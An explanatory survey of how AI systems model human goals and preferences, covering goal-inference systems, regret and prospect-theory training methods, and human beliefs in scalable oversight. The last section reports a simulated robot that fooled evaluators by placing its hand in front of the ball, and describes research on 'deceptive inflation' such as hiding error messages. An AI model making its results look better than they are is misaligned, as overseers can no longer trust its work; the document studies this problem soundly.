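| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping or carrying on |

A robot is carrying coffee over a laptop. Its owner is equally likely to worry about spills or to care only about speed. She can push the arm away from the laptop or do nothing. If she worries about spills, the new path is worth 2 more to her than the original, and if she cares only about speed, it is worth 1 less. With β at 1, she pushes with probability 88 per cent in the first case and 27 per cent in the second. A push therefore raises the probability that she worries about spills from 50 to 77 per cent.

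If she sits still, it falls to 14 per cent. This inference is sound only if she could have pushed the arm. If she was looking out of the window, she had no choice, and the robot learns nothing from her stillness. The framework makes it easy to combine different kinds of evidence, because the machine multiplies their likelihoods, but someone still has to specify what the options were.

### Interpreting instructions with a language model

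Commands are hard to handle this way because a person could say almost anything. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues use a language model to handle them in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024). They describe their system, CLIPS, as applying reward-rational choice to actions and words together.

CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan for herself and the assistant but mentions only a few important steps to save effort. For each possible goal, a planning program works out such a plan, and the language model estimates how likely she would be to choose her exact words to express steps from it. CLIPS multiplies this estimate by the probability of her actions under the plan and by the goal's prior probability, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

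In the maze, a player might ask for "the red key" when there are three. CLIPS picks up the one that helps her reach the gem she is walking towards. If she asks for one red key but needs two, it fetches both. If she could plausibly be after either of two gems, it unlocks the door that leads to both.

CLIPS counts only the person's actions and words as evidence of her goal. If it also treated its own past behaviour as part of her plan, it would infer from its inaction so far that she wanted something that required no help.

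They tested it on 30 maze problems and 25 household problems, such as setting a table. The results table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal.

| Method | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Her words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Her actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, without a cognitive model | 0.29 | not tested |
| Human observers | 0.67 | not tested |

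Words and actions together were much more useful than either alone. The comparison with GPT-4V is less fair, because GPT-4V is now an old model and received only the last frame of an animation that the human observers watched in full. To measure how much CLIPS helped, the researchers used a simulated person who followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do.

*SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system for speech that is hard to hear. The robot normally acts on the transcript, but if the result seems doubtful, it infers the speaker's goal from what she is doing. If she is making a salad, she probably said "tomato" and not "potato". The robot identified its task correctly 74 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a pipeline that used the same transcripts without this step, 70 per cent for Gemini and 80 per cent for people. Gemini's transcripts had fewer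 wrong words, so inferring the speaker's goal was more useful here than transcribing her words more accurately.

In both systems, researchers wrote the list of goals and the rules of the world by hand. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, have a language model write them. In their system, LIRAS, Gemini 2.0 Flash turns a description and pictures of a scene into a formal model of what exists, which actions are possible, and what the person in the scene might want or believe. A separate program then does the Bayesian inference. The description covers the scene's rules and contains no instructions, so this is a test of interpretation in a broader sense.

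The researchers compared LIRAS's ratings with those of human observers. In the food-truck task, observers judge what a student believes and wants as she looks for lunch. In the astronaut task, they judge how hard each terrain is to cross and how much each package is worth. The numbers are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | LIRAS | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | OpenAI o3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
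| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Maze, usual rules | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Maze, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Maze, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Maze, keys for doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Maze, two players | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

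The improvement over Gemini alone comes mainly from the explicit inference. When Gemini wrote the formal model but then judged the goals itself, the correlations on the first four tasks fell to between −0.08 and 0.20. But o3, a stronger language model, matched or beat LIRAS on several tasks without a cognitive model. A cognitive model may therefore help mostly by making inferences that a weaker language model can't, and language models have improved a great deal since o3.

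Recent results with language models alone suggest the same thing. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tests them on building instructions that leave out details. When the speaker relied on the listener to fill in the details, GPT filled them in as intended in 98 per cent of cases, Claude in 92.4 per cent and Gemini in 88.8 per cent. When feedback suggested that this reading was probably wrong, GPT's rate fell to 79 per cent and Gemini's to 70, while Claude's stayed at 92.4. Some people also keep to their first reading in this situation, while others start to vary it. According to *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), Tomcat, a system that only prompts a language model with a few worked examples, matched human participants at inferring what someone meant by an incomplete instruction.

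A machine therefore no longer needs a separate cognitive model to interpret instructions well, at least when they are short and the speaker is cooperative. But a separate model still lets a developer see and change its assumptions about people, for example by adding that they sometimes give in to temptation.

Some newer systems keep the Bayesian structure but use a language model as the cognitive model. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together, and only the person knows what her side should look like. For each possible target, the language model predicts what she would plausibly do, and the robot compares this prediction with what she did. The assumptions about human psychology are therefore implicit in the language model.

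Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) also avoid a fixed list of goals in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their system, BALI, helps a person cook. A language model proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done, scores them, and updates the list as the person continues. In simulated cooking and a small real-world trial, BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only words or only actions.

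BALI can also ask questions. It measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all are equally likely, and it asks when

−Σ P(g) log P(g) > cost of interrupting × log(number of goals)

The penalty for asking a question is highest just after BALI has asked one and falls as time passes. In the doughnut example, which has two goals, uncertainty is 97 per cent of its maximum when the probability of doughnuts is 60 per cent, and 29 per cent of its maximum when the probability is 95 per cent. If the penalty were 0.5, BALI would ask in the first case but not in the second.

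### People who teach on purpose

In active learning, the machine chooses its own questions, and a question also reveals something about what the machine expects. If a robot asks a cook "red or white sauce?", she learns that it expects pasta and can correct it if she is making soup. In *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) classify such exchanges by how far each side reasons about the other.

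| Level | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Answers from her own preferences and ignores what the machine believes |
| 2 | Machine | Chooses the questions whose answers should tell it most about her |
| 3 | Person | Infers from the questions what the machine believes, and answers so as to correct it |
| 4 | Machine | Expects this, and also uses questions to show her what it believes |
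| 5 | Person | Considers whether a question is a request for information or a way of telling her something |

Most of the methods described so far assume a person who acts or answers literally. A deliberate teacher instead chooses the answer that will leave the machine with the most accurate belief:

P(answer) ∝ exp(β × probability the machine will then give to her true preferences)

Someone who simply states a preference and someone who is deliberately teaching can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a customer wants a luxury car, but a car-shopping website puts the probability of that at only 10 per cent. It shows her two fairly cheap cars and asks which she prefers. A luxury buyer would choose the cheaper one 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it looks better, while customers as a whole would choose it 80 per cent of the time. If she picks the cheaper car, the website's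 probability that she wants luxury falls to 0.10 × 0.6/0.8, or 7.5 per cent. If she picks the more expensive one, it rises to 0.10 × 0.4/0.2, or 20 per cent. If β, the weight she gives to being informative, is 10, a customer who is deliberately teaching the website picks the more expensive car 78 per cent of the time, even though she slightly prefers the cheaper one.

She has misreported her preference between these two cars to convey her preferences about cars in general. If the website takes her answer literally, it will learn those general preferences but may also recommend a car she doesn't want. It can avoid this by assuming she is teaching, but then it will read too much into the answers of someone who was just clicking on the nicer picture.

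Keurulainen and colleagues simulated customers who reason about the website. When the website assigned a fairly high probability to one customer group, the simulated customer could estimate the website's belief well from five of its questions. When the probability was split between bargain hunters and luxury buyers, 20 questions revealed roughly which two price levels the belief centred on, but not always the exact belief. In another simulation, a customer from the less likely group detected that the website had misjudged her and chose examples to correct it.

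The customers were all simulated, and they were programmed with exact knowledge of how the website selects its questions. The researchers cite an earlier study, by Colella and colleagues in 2020, in which people did learn to steer a learning system to better results, but those people could see all of the system's estimates. A shopper sees only two cars and a button, and she may not realise that the cars shown reflect what the website has inferred about her.

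## What does a rating or a comparison say about what a person wants?

Unlike the car buyer, labellers seldom answer strategically, but the meaning of their answers still depends on how they reach them. The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference between two scores into a chance of preferring one option, but it doesn't specify what people base those scores on. Researchers have proposed several accounts of this, and the same click can lead to different conclusions depending on which account is used.

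### Judging results or judging decisions

Much early work on RLHF had people compare short clips of a robot or a game character. Researchers usually assumed that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. In Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the proposal is that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best it could have done. Both accounts use the Bradley–Terry formula. The sum-of-rewards model scores a clip by its total reward, while the regret model scores it by its regret, with less regret counting as better:

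regret: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

regret of a clip = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

The value of a position is the most total reward that can still be collected from there. If a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step gives a reward of −1, the value of its position is −5.

| Clip | Reward during the clip | Value at the end | Regret |
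|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the destination | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the sum-of-rewards model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent will prefer the clip in which the van is going the right way.

The models can also predict opposite preferences between two clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the clips, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher total reward.

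When luck plays a part, the regret model compares the average result of an action with the average result of the best action available. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $1,000, so buying one loses $1 on average. A clip of someone winning has a total reward of $998, and the sum-of-rewards model predicts that practically everyone will prefer it to a clip of someone keeping their money. The regret model assigns the buyer a regret of $1 even though she won, and predicts that 73 per cent will prefer the clip of the person who bought nothing.

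### What comparisons can leave out

Even if people did judge clips by total reward, their comparisons might not reveal the goal. If each of the van's steps had a reward of 1 instead of −1, both two-step clips would total 2, and people would still be indifferent between them. More generally, adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length. But with a reward of 1 per step, the van should drive around forever instead of arriving.

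Risk causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent can stay safe and get 0, or take an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. On average, the gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Labellers who compare outcomes without error will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers can't show whether the agent should gamble. Random errors would make the answers more informative, because labellers would confuse two outcomes more often when their values were close.

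Labellers who judge by regret would change their answers in both examples, because the best course of action has changed. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, covering every pair of clips, always lead to a reward function with the right optimal policies. This is a good reason to want people to judge by regret, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### Testing the regret model on people

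Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts by driving the van themselves, so the researchers knew the reward function and could check each model's predictions directly.

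They kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On the usual loss, where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better, the sum-of-rewards model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. In other words, the models typically gave people's actual answers a probability of 54 and 57 per cent. (Participants could also answer "same", which neither model can predict, so some of the shortfall was unavoidable.)

The regret model therefore describes people's comparisons better than the sum-of-rewards model does, but still not very well. The test gave the sum-of-rewards model an advantage, though, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. They did this because the policies it produced from the first batch did worse than driving at random.

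Both models learned reward functions from the comparisons, and these led to near-optimal driving every time the models had about 180 comparisons or more. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model succeeded more often. A better model of the labeller is most useful when feedback is scarce.

The participants had advantages that most labellers lack. They knew what everything was worth, which people rarely know in real tasks, and the researchers excluded anyone who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep. These advantages matter because someone who can't recognise a good decision can't judge how far another decision falls short of it. However, the result isn't limited to perfect judges, because the researchers made the best route hard to find.

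*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) investigates why the sum-of-rewards model has worked so well in practice if it describes people badly. If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they are adding up rewards, the learner's scores measure how much worse each action is than the best one. In the van example, a step towards the destination scores 0 and a step away scores −2. If the learner estimates these scores accurately, a van that maximises them still drives straight to its destination, so a developer can be wrong about how the labellers judge and get the right behaviour.

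### Keeping track of who produced the behaviour

Knox and colleagues' formula values the end of a clip as if the agent will act perfectly from then on, even if the clip ends with a clumsy robot holding a cup it will probably drop. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, therefore calculate regret from what the policy that produced the clip would actually achieve afterwards. Their method, PPL, labels each clip with that policy, because a learner without the label may mistake the robot's clumsiness for bad luck.

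PPL trains the robot's policy directly from the comparisons, without first fitting a reward function. Its score for an action is

α × [log(probability of the action under the best policy) − later divergence of the clip's policy from the best policy]

The constant α sets the scale, and the divergence is the KL divergence summed over the following steps. Training treats the policy being learned as the best one and adjusts it until the preferred clips score higher.

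The researchers tested PPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, including opening a drawer and picking objects out of a bin. CPL is an earlier method that treats every clip as if the best policy had produced it, and P-IQL first learns an ordinary reward function. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks.

| Training data | PPL | CPL | P-IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar skill, all pairs compared | 68% | 51% | 63% |
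| Similar skill, each clip compared once | 72% | 51% | 69% |
| Mixed skill, all pairs compared | 57% | 34% | 52% |
| Mixed skill, each clip compared once | 66% | 40% | 58% |

The labels help, since PPL beat CPL by the most when the clips came from policies of mixed skill. PPL's advantage over an ordinary reward function is less consistent. In the last row, PPL beat P-IQL on three tasks and lost on the other three, although it used only about 6 per cent as many parameters.

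Cho and colleagues used a trained program, rather than people, to compare these clips. The program estimated each clip's regret and chose the clip with less. PPL therefore learned from choices that fit its assumptions exactly, and the experiment can't show whether people choose that way.

### Regret in language models

When two complete chatbot answers respond to the same prompt, the difference in their regrets under Knox and colleagues' formula is just the difference in their total rewards, because both answers start from the same position and neither can earn anything more once it is finished. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, look instead at the steps within an answer. They argue that someone reading half a solution imagines how it will continue and what the writer could have done differently.

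Their method, RePO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model until preferred answers score higher:

DPO score = β × log(probability of the answer under the new model / probability under the original model)

RePO scores individual steps and adds a term for the rest of the answer:

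RePO score = α × [log(new / original) + average over later steps of log(new / writer)]

Here "new", "original" and "writer" are the probabilities of a step under the model being trained, the model it started from and the model that wrote the answer, respectively. If "new" is half of "writer" for each later step, the average is log 0.5, or −0.69, and the current step gets less credit.

Kim and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models and had GPT-4 Turbo judge their answers on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following. With a correction for answer length, the smaller model won 36.6 per cent of its comparisons after training with RePO and 23.9 per cent after DPO. The larger model won 55.1 per cent after RePO and 32.9 per cent after DPO.

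RePO also did better than DPO on most of the maths tests. The researchers think this is partly because regret automatically favours finished solutions. To test this, they added as many as 30,000 pairs in which a complete correct solution was preferred to the same solution with its ending cut off. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the smaller DPO model's accuracy from 72.6 to 77.7 per cent and hardly changed RePO's 80.5. But their main results list the same DPO model at 77.3 per cent without the extra pairs, so it is unclear how much the pairs helped.

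As with PPL, the experiments involved no human judgements. Language models wrote the answers and supplied the preferences for the instruction-following data, and for maths a correct solution counted as preferred to an incorrect one. RePO may be a good training method even if people don't think in terms of regret. However, KTO, which is based on prospect theory, beat RePO on a harder instruction-following test with both models, and on all five maths tests with the larger one.

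### Gains, losses and rare events

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices between gambles. Measured from a reference point, its median version is

value of a gain = gain^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × loss^0.88

A gain of $100 then has a subjective value of about 58 and a loss of $100 a value of about −129, which is why many people turn down a coin flip to win or lose $100.

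KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) applies this idea to a language model's answers. In place of money, it uses r, the logarithm of how much more likely training has made an answer. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model now gives. The original curve was numerically unstable in training, so the researchers replaced it with an S-shaped one, S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)):

value of a good answer = λ_D × S(β(r − z))

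value of a bad answer = λ_U × S(β(z − r))

Training raises the total value by making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The curve flattens at both ends, so an answer far from the reference point has little influence on the model. When β is 1, an answer at the reference point has about 14 times as much influence as one 4 units away.

Loss aversion comes only from the two λs. Setting λ_U above λ_D makes avoiding bad answers more important than producing good ones. If the two are equal, there is no loss aversion, and only the reference point and the flattening curve remain from prospect theory.

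KTO is practical because it needs only a thumbs up or down for each answer, which is cheaper to collect than comparisons and which many products collect already. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they split DPO's comparisons into separate good and bad answers. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90 per cent fewer examples of good answers.

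It is less clear that the psychology is responsible. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, already belong to a family of "human-aware" methods with similar value curves. Members of this family did better than two methods outside it, but the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. A version of PPO that gave every good answer +1 and every bad one −1 did as well as DPO on all but the largest model. The researchers conclude that no method in the family is best everywhere.

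KTO also uses its model of human psychology differently from the programs that infer goals from behaviour. The doughnut program modelled temptation to infer what the person wanted apart from it. KTO uses prospect theory to estimate how a loss-averse person would value an answer, then trains the language model to increase that value, without trying to remove loss aversion from people's ratings.

KTO left out the half of prospect theory that describes how people distort probabilities. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds it. In one example, a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 20 per cent and $50 with a probability of 60 per cent. Someone who overweights extreme outcomes might treat these probabilities as 30 and 50 per cent.

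The researchers use this to explain why online training, in which a scoring system judges new answers as the model produces them, usually works better than offline training on a fixed set. They argue that fresh answers come closer to what people think the model is likely to say. They also show that clipping, which limits how much training can gain by changing the probability of a word or part of a word, has the same mathematical form as a special case of this distortion. Engineers introduced clipping just to keep training stable, and Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human* describes the match as accidental.

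If this explanation is right, developers could get the same benefit from old data by adding the distortion deliberately. The humanline method makes two changes to offline training:

1. Every few steps, it updates the reference model to a recent version of the model in training, so that the standard of comparison keeps up.
2. It clips the ratio between the two models' probabilities to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss.

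On instruction-following, online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training, and humanline closed the gap using the offline data. With GRPO, a simplified relative of PPO, humanline ran more than six times as fast as online training. On a maths test, a humanline model that collected new answers 64 times less often matched the online model's accuracy of 59.3 per cent. Humanline doesn't make up for poor data, and results were worse when the reference model assigned the training answers very low probability. Kawin Ethayarajh told Chicago Booth that the developers of the Chinese coding model GLM-5 have used a related combination of online and humanline training.

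The method clearly works, but the psychological explanation is much less certain. Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to measure how people perceive a language model's probabilities, and instead assume that people distort them in the same way as in decisions about money. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which they justify by arguing that people's standards change, not that people distort probabilities. The gain on maths is also hard to explain psychologically, because a program can check an answer regardless of how likely anyone thought it was. The researchers suggest that the method may help there because mathematical reasoning still uses human language. A simpler possibility is that both changes keep training stable.

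### Shortcuts in choosing who gets a kidney

Regret and prospect theory describe people in general, but individuals simplify decisions in their own ways. In interviews about which of two patients should receive a kidney, some people cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others counted the features that favoured each patient and chose the patient with more. One participant worried that AI systems "don't think like a human". In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) developed a way to learn each person's shortcuts from their choices.

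Their model has two stages. An editing rule first converts each feature of a patient into a number of points. It can ignore the feature, apply a threshold or make each extra unit count for less. The model then adds up the points and compares the totals:

P(A gets the kidney) = S(total points for A − total points for B)

Suppose two patients differ only in that A has one dependent and B has three. A linear model that gives 0.8 points per dependent predicts that B will get the kidney 83 per cent of the time. A model with an editing rule that gives 2 points for having any dependents scores the patients equally, so it predicts that B will get the kidney 50 per cent of the time.

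An editing rule can also depend on another feature. For example, the years of life a patient would gain might count only if the patient has no dependents.

Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from five conditions, or axioms. The last two are alternatives.

| Axiom | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Complementarity | Swapping the order of the patients doesn't change who is chosen. |
| Weak transitivity | How often someone chooses Ann over Bob, and Bob over Cal, determines how often they choose Ann over Cal. |
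| Codomain span | For any patient and any probability, there is another patient who would produce that probability. |
| Noninteractive compositionality | The effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone. |
| Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same holds, except that a few chosen features can affect how the others count. |

The first three imply that each patient has an overall score and that the choice depends on the difference between scores through an S-shaped curve. With the fourth, the overall score is a sum of separate scores for each feature. Replacing the fourth with the fifth lets those separate scores depend on the chosen features. Bradley–Terry uses one particular S-shaped curve. If the editing rules are straight lines, the result is logistic regression, one of the most common methods in statistics.

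Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant in two existing studies, one with 15 people and one with 40. The patients in the first study differed in their dependents, years of life gained, alcohol consumption and criminal record. In the second, they differed in elderly dependents, years gained, time spent waiting, working hours after the transplant and obesity. The researchers trained each model on 70 per cent of a person's choices and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times. They also created five simulated decision-makers that used shortcuts from the interviews.

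| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Smooth curve for each feature | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicts real people's choices no better than logistic regression. For a participant called P4, it was right 78 per cent of the time and logistic regression 76 per cent, but accuracy varied by about 5 or 6 points between repetitions. The two-stage model did reveal more about how P4 decided, whereas logistic regression found only which features mattered. It found that dependents and drinking mattered most and criminal record hardly at all. It also found that the step from no dependents to one mattered much more than the step from one to two, and that years of life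 gained counted only for patients without dependents.

The best evidence that the method can find shortcuts comes from the simulated people, because the researchers knew which rules they used. One simulated person gave a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, and the fitted model showed a jump at about six years. But the simulated people used the kinds of rule that the model was built to express. Nobody has checked whether P4 would recognise the rules attributed to them, and the researchers say that user studies are still needed.

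This matters because models with similar predictions for ordinary cases can differ on unusual ones. If few patients in the data have more than two dependents, the linear and threshold rules will have similar accuracy, but they could still lead to opposite decisions about a patient with six.

### How long people take to choose

Choices show which option someone prefers, while the time they take can indicate how strongly. In an evidence accumulation model, strong preferences produce quick decisions because the evidence reaches the threshold sooner. The simplest drift-diffusion model, the best-known version, makes these predictions:

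P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here v is the strength of the preference for A, a is the amount of evidence the person requires, and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. The values of v and a in this table are invented, and the time units are arbitrary.

| Person | v | a | Chooses A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
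| Strong preference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Weak preference, careful | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Weak preference, careless | 0.5 | 0.25 | 56% | 0.06 |

If the first two people each click on A once, their clicks look identical, but the second person usually clicks sooner. A reward model that used the timing could infer a larger difference in value from the quicker click.

Careless people choose fastest and almost at random, so a learner that treats every quick click as a strong preference would make serious errors. The learner needs several decisions from the same person to separate caution from strength of preference. Response times are also harder to interpret for text, because someone comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading them.

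In the kidney studies, Cousins and colleagues included a drift-diffusion model, the only one to use reaction times. It was 89 per cent accurate in the first study and 88 per cent in the second, slightly below logistic regression. Reaction times therefore didn't help predict who would get the kidney. But accuracy only measures whether a model picks the right patient, so this test wouldn't detect any improvement in estimating how strongly people felt. A better test would use the estimated strengths to predict new trade-offs, such as how many extra years of life would make someone change their mind.

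### Fitting the labellers to the model

Developers could also change how people give feedback instead of changing the model. Knox and colleagues ask which preference model we would want people to follow if we could choose, and their proofs support the regret model. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge, but they didn't test this.

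A developer might replace "Which clip is better?" with "In which clip did the driver make better decisions?" With the second question, the developer asks labellers to ignore luck, as the regret model assumes they do. Labellers could also practise on examples with known answers, such as the winning lottery ticket. The aim is to change only how people express what they want.

Training labellers to answer by a particular method is probably easier than finding a model that fits everyone's natural way of answering, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. A labeller who doesn't know the best move in a chess position can't report how far another move falls short of it, however clearly the question is worded. Labellers may also pick up the developer's opinions about what is good from the practice examples, along with the method. A developer could check for this by asking trained and untrained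 labellers about cases where the method shouldn't matter, such as two routes that both reach their destination without relying on luck. If the two groups answer differently, the training has probably changed their opinions about what is good as well as their method.

### When the more accurate model copies a mistake

A model that describes people faithfully will also describe their mistakes. Suppose someone choosing between patients tends to pick the one on the left. Adding a constant b to the formula captures this:

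P(left-hand patient) = S(points for left − points for right + b)

If b is 0.4, the person chooses the left-hand patient 60 per cent of the time when the two have equal points. Including b makes the predictions more accurate, but nobody would want a hospital to allocate kidneys by position on a screen. The developer should include b when learning from the person's choices, so that the bias towards the left doesn't distort the points, and set it to zero when the system makes decisions.

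The model from Cousins and colleagues leaves out b because their first axiom rules out any effect of order. They acknowledge that real people break this axiom and sometimes the transitivity axiom, and they ask whether a system that follows the axioms is aligned with the process people use or with an idealised version of it. If people do favour one side, leaving out b makes the model less accurate, and it can bias the estimates of the points unless the patients appear in random order.

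Position on a screen is an easy case because everyone agrees that it shouldn't matter. P4's near-indifference between one dependent and two is harder to interpret. P4 may believe that everyone with a family to support deserves the same priority, or may just be trying to get through a long series of comparisons with less effort. Both would produce the same choices, so the developer can't find out whether to copy the rule by predicting those choices more accurately, but might find out by asking P4.

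## What if people misjudge what the machine has done?

P4 had accurate descriptions of both patients, but people who judge a machine's behaviour may be wrong about what it did and so reward something that never happened. Their mistake is about the machine, whereas a false belief can also mislead someone in her own planning, as when she walks to a noodle shop that is closed.

### The hand in front of the ball

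OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that asking people to compare short video clips worked well when the behaviour was easy to judge. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time.

Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping on video. Evaluators approved of what they thought was a grasp, and training made the movement more common. This didn't require any intention to deceive. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so evaluators could judge depth.

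That remedy depended on someone noticing the trick. Leon Lang and others analysed the general problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Training can favour what they call deceptive inflation, where a machine makes its results look better than they are, for instance by hiding an error message. It can also favour what they call overjustification, where a machine gives up some real performance to convince people that it is doing well, for instance by spending time on a detailed log that nobody needs.

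### Separating what happened from what the person believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose accounting for the person's mistake when interpreting the feedback. (Scalable oversight means supervising machines whose work people can't reliably check.) Their approach has four parts:

1. There is a list of features that a person might care about, such as "grasped" and "only in front". Each has a value to the person, which the machine doesn't know.
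2. Each behaviour really contains some of these features.
3. The person, who sees only part of the behaviour, believes that it contains certain features. A human belief model predicts these beliefs.
4. The person's feedback is the value of the features they believe are there.

In symbols, with w for the value of a feature:

true value of a behaviour = Σ w(feature) × amount really present

feedback = Σ w(feature) × amount the person believes is present

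The same values appear in both lines, so the machine can estimate them from the feedback and then use them to score what really happened. In the robot hand example, suppose the person gives 1 for a grasp and 0 for a hand that is only in front of the ball.

| Video | What really happened | What the person believes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp, front camera | Grasped | Grasped | 1 |
| Fake grasp, front camera | Only in front | Grasped | 1 |
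| Fake grasp, side camera | Only in front | Only in front | 0 |

With only the two front-camera videos, a machine that takes the feedback literally will conclude that both behaviours are worth 1. It may then learn whichever is easier, probably the fake. A machine with the belief model will conclude only that grasping is worth 1, because the person believed they saw a grasp both times. It still can't tell what being only in front is worth, since the person never knowingly judged it. If it considers positive and negative values for that equally plausible, it should prefer to grasp.

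In the side camera's view, the person recognises the fake and gives it 0, so the machine can conclude that being only in front is worth 0. It can then also correct the praise for the second video, even if the person never finds out about the mistake.

### Ambiguity and completeness

With the front camera alone, "only in front" could be worth 0, 5 or −3, and the predicted feedback would be the same. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty ambiguity. It consists of every change to the values of behaviours that would leave all the feedback unchanged. A belief model is complete if no such change exists, so the feedback determines the value of every possible behaviour. Adding one side view makes the model complete, whereas adding more front-camera videos of the same two movements would not.

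The person's beliefs don't have to be accurate for this to work. Suppose the video is blurry, so that the person thinks a real grasp is 80 per cent likely to be a grasp and a fake one 60 per cent likely. If g is the value of grasping and f the value of being only in front, the person's average feedback gives two equations:

0.8g + 0.2f = 0.8

0.6g + 0.4f = 0.6

The only solution is g = 1 and f = 0, so the machine can still work out what the person wants even though they misjudge the fake more often than not. But small errors in the feedback have a large effect on the solution when the person can barely tell the two behaviours apart. If the scores were 0.75 and 0.65, the machine would infer that g is 0.85 and f is 0.35.

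Lang and Forré also discuss an evaluator who misses a flaw in some code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program does something useful, worth 5, but has a flaw worth −8. The evaluator sees only the useful part and gives the program 5, so the score contains no information about how much the evaluator would mind the flaw. If a second program does the same useful thing and has the same flaw in plain sight, the evaluator gives it −3. The difference between the two scores is the value of the flaw, −8, so the first program is really worth −3 as well.

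This is the most attractive part of the theory, because people could supervise work that they can't check directly. If they missed a flaw in a long program, they would only have to recognise the same flaw somewhere else, perhaps in a much shorter program. If a flaw is too subtle for people to recognise anywhere, their feedback can't reveal what they think of it. The machine also needs a way to detect that the long program contains the flaw and that the evaluator missed it. In a simulation, the computer has the exact position of the robot's hand, but there is no equivalent record of the flaws in a program.

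### Replacing the exact belief model with a broader one

Nobody can write down exactly which features a person has in mind and what they believe about each video. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model could be used instead. They answer that it could if it "covers" the person's actual belief model. This means that, whatever values the person has, some setting of the covering model gives the same feedback and the same true value for every behaviour as the person's own model.

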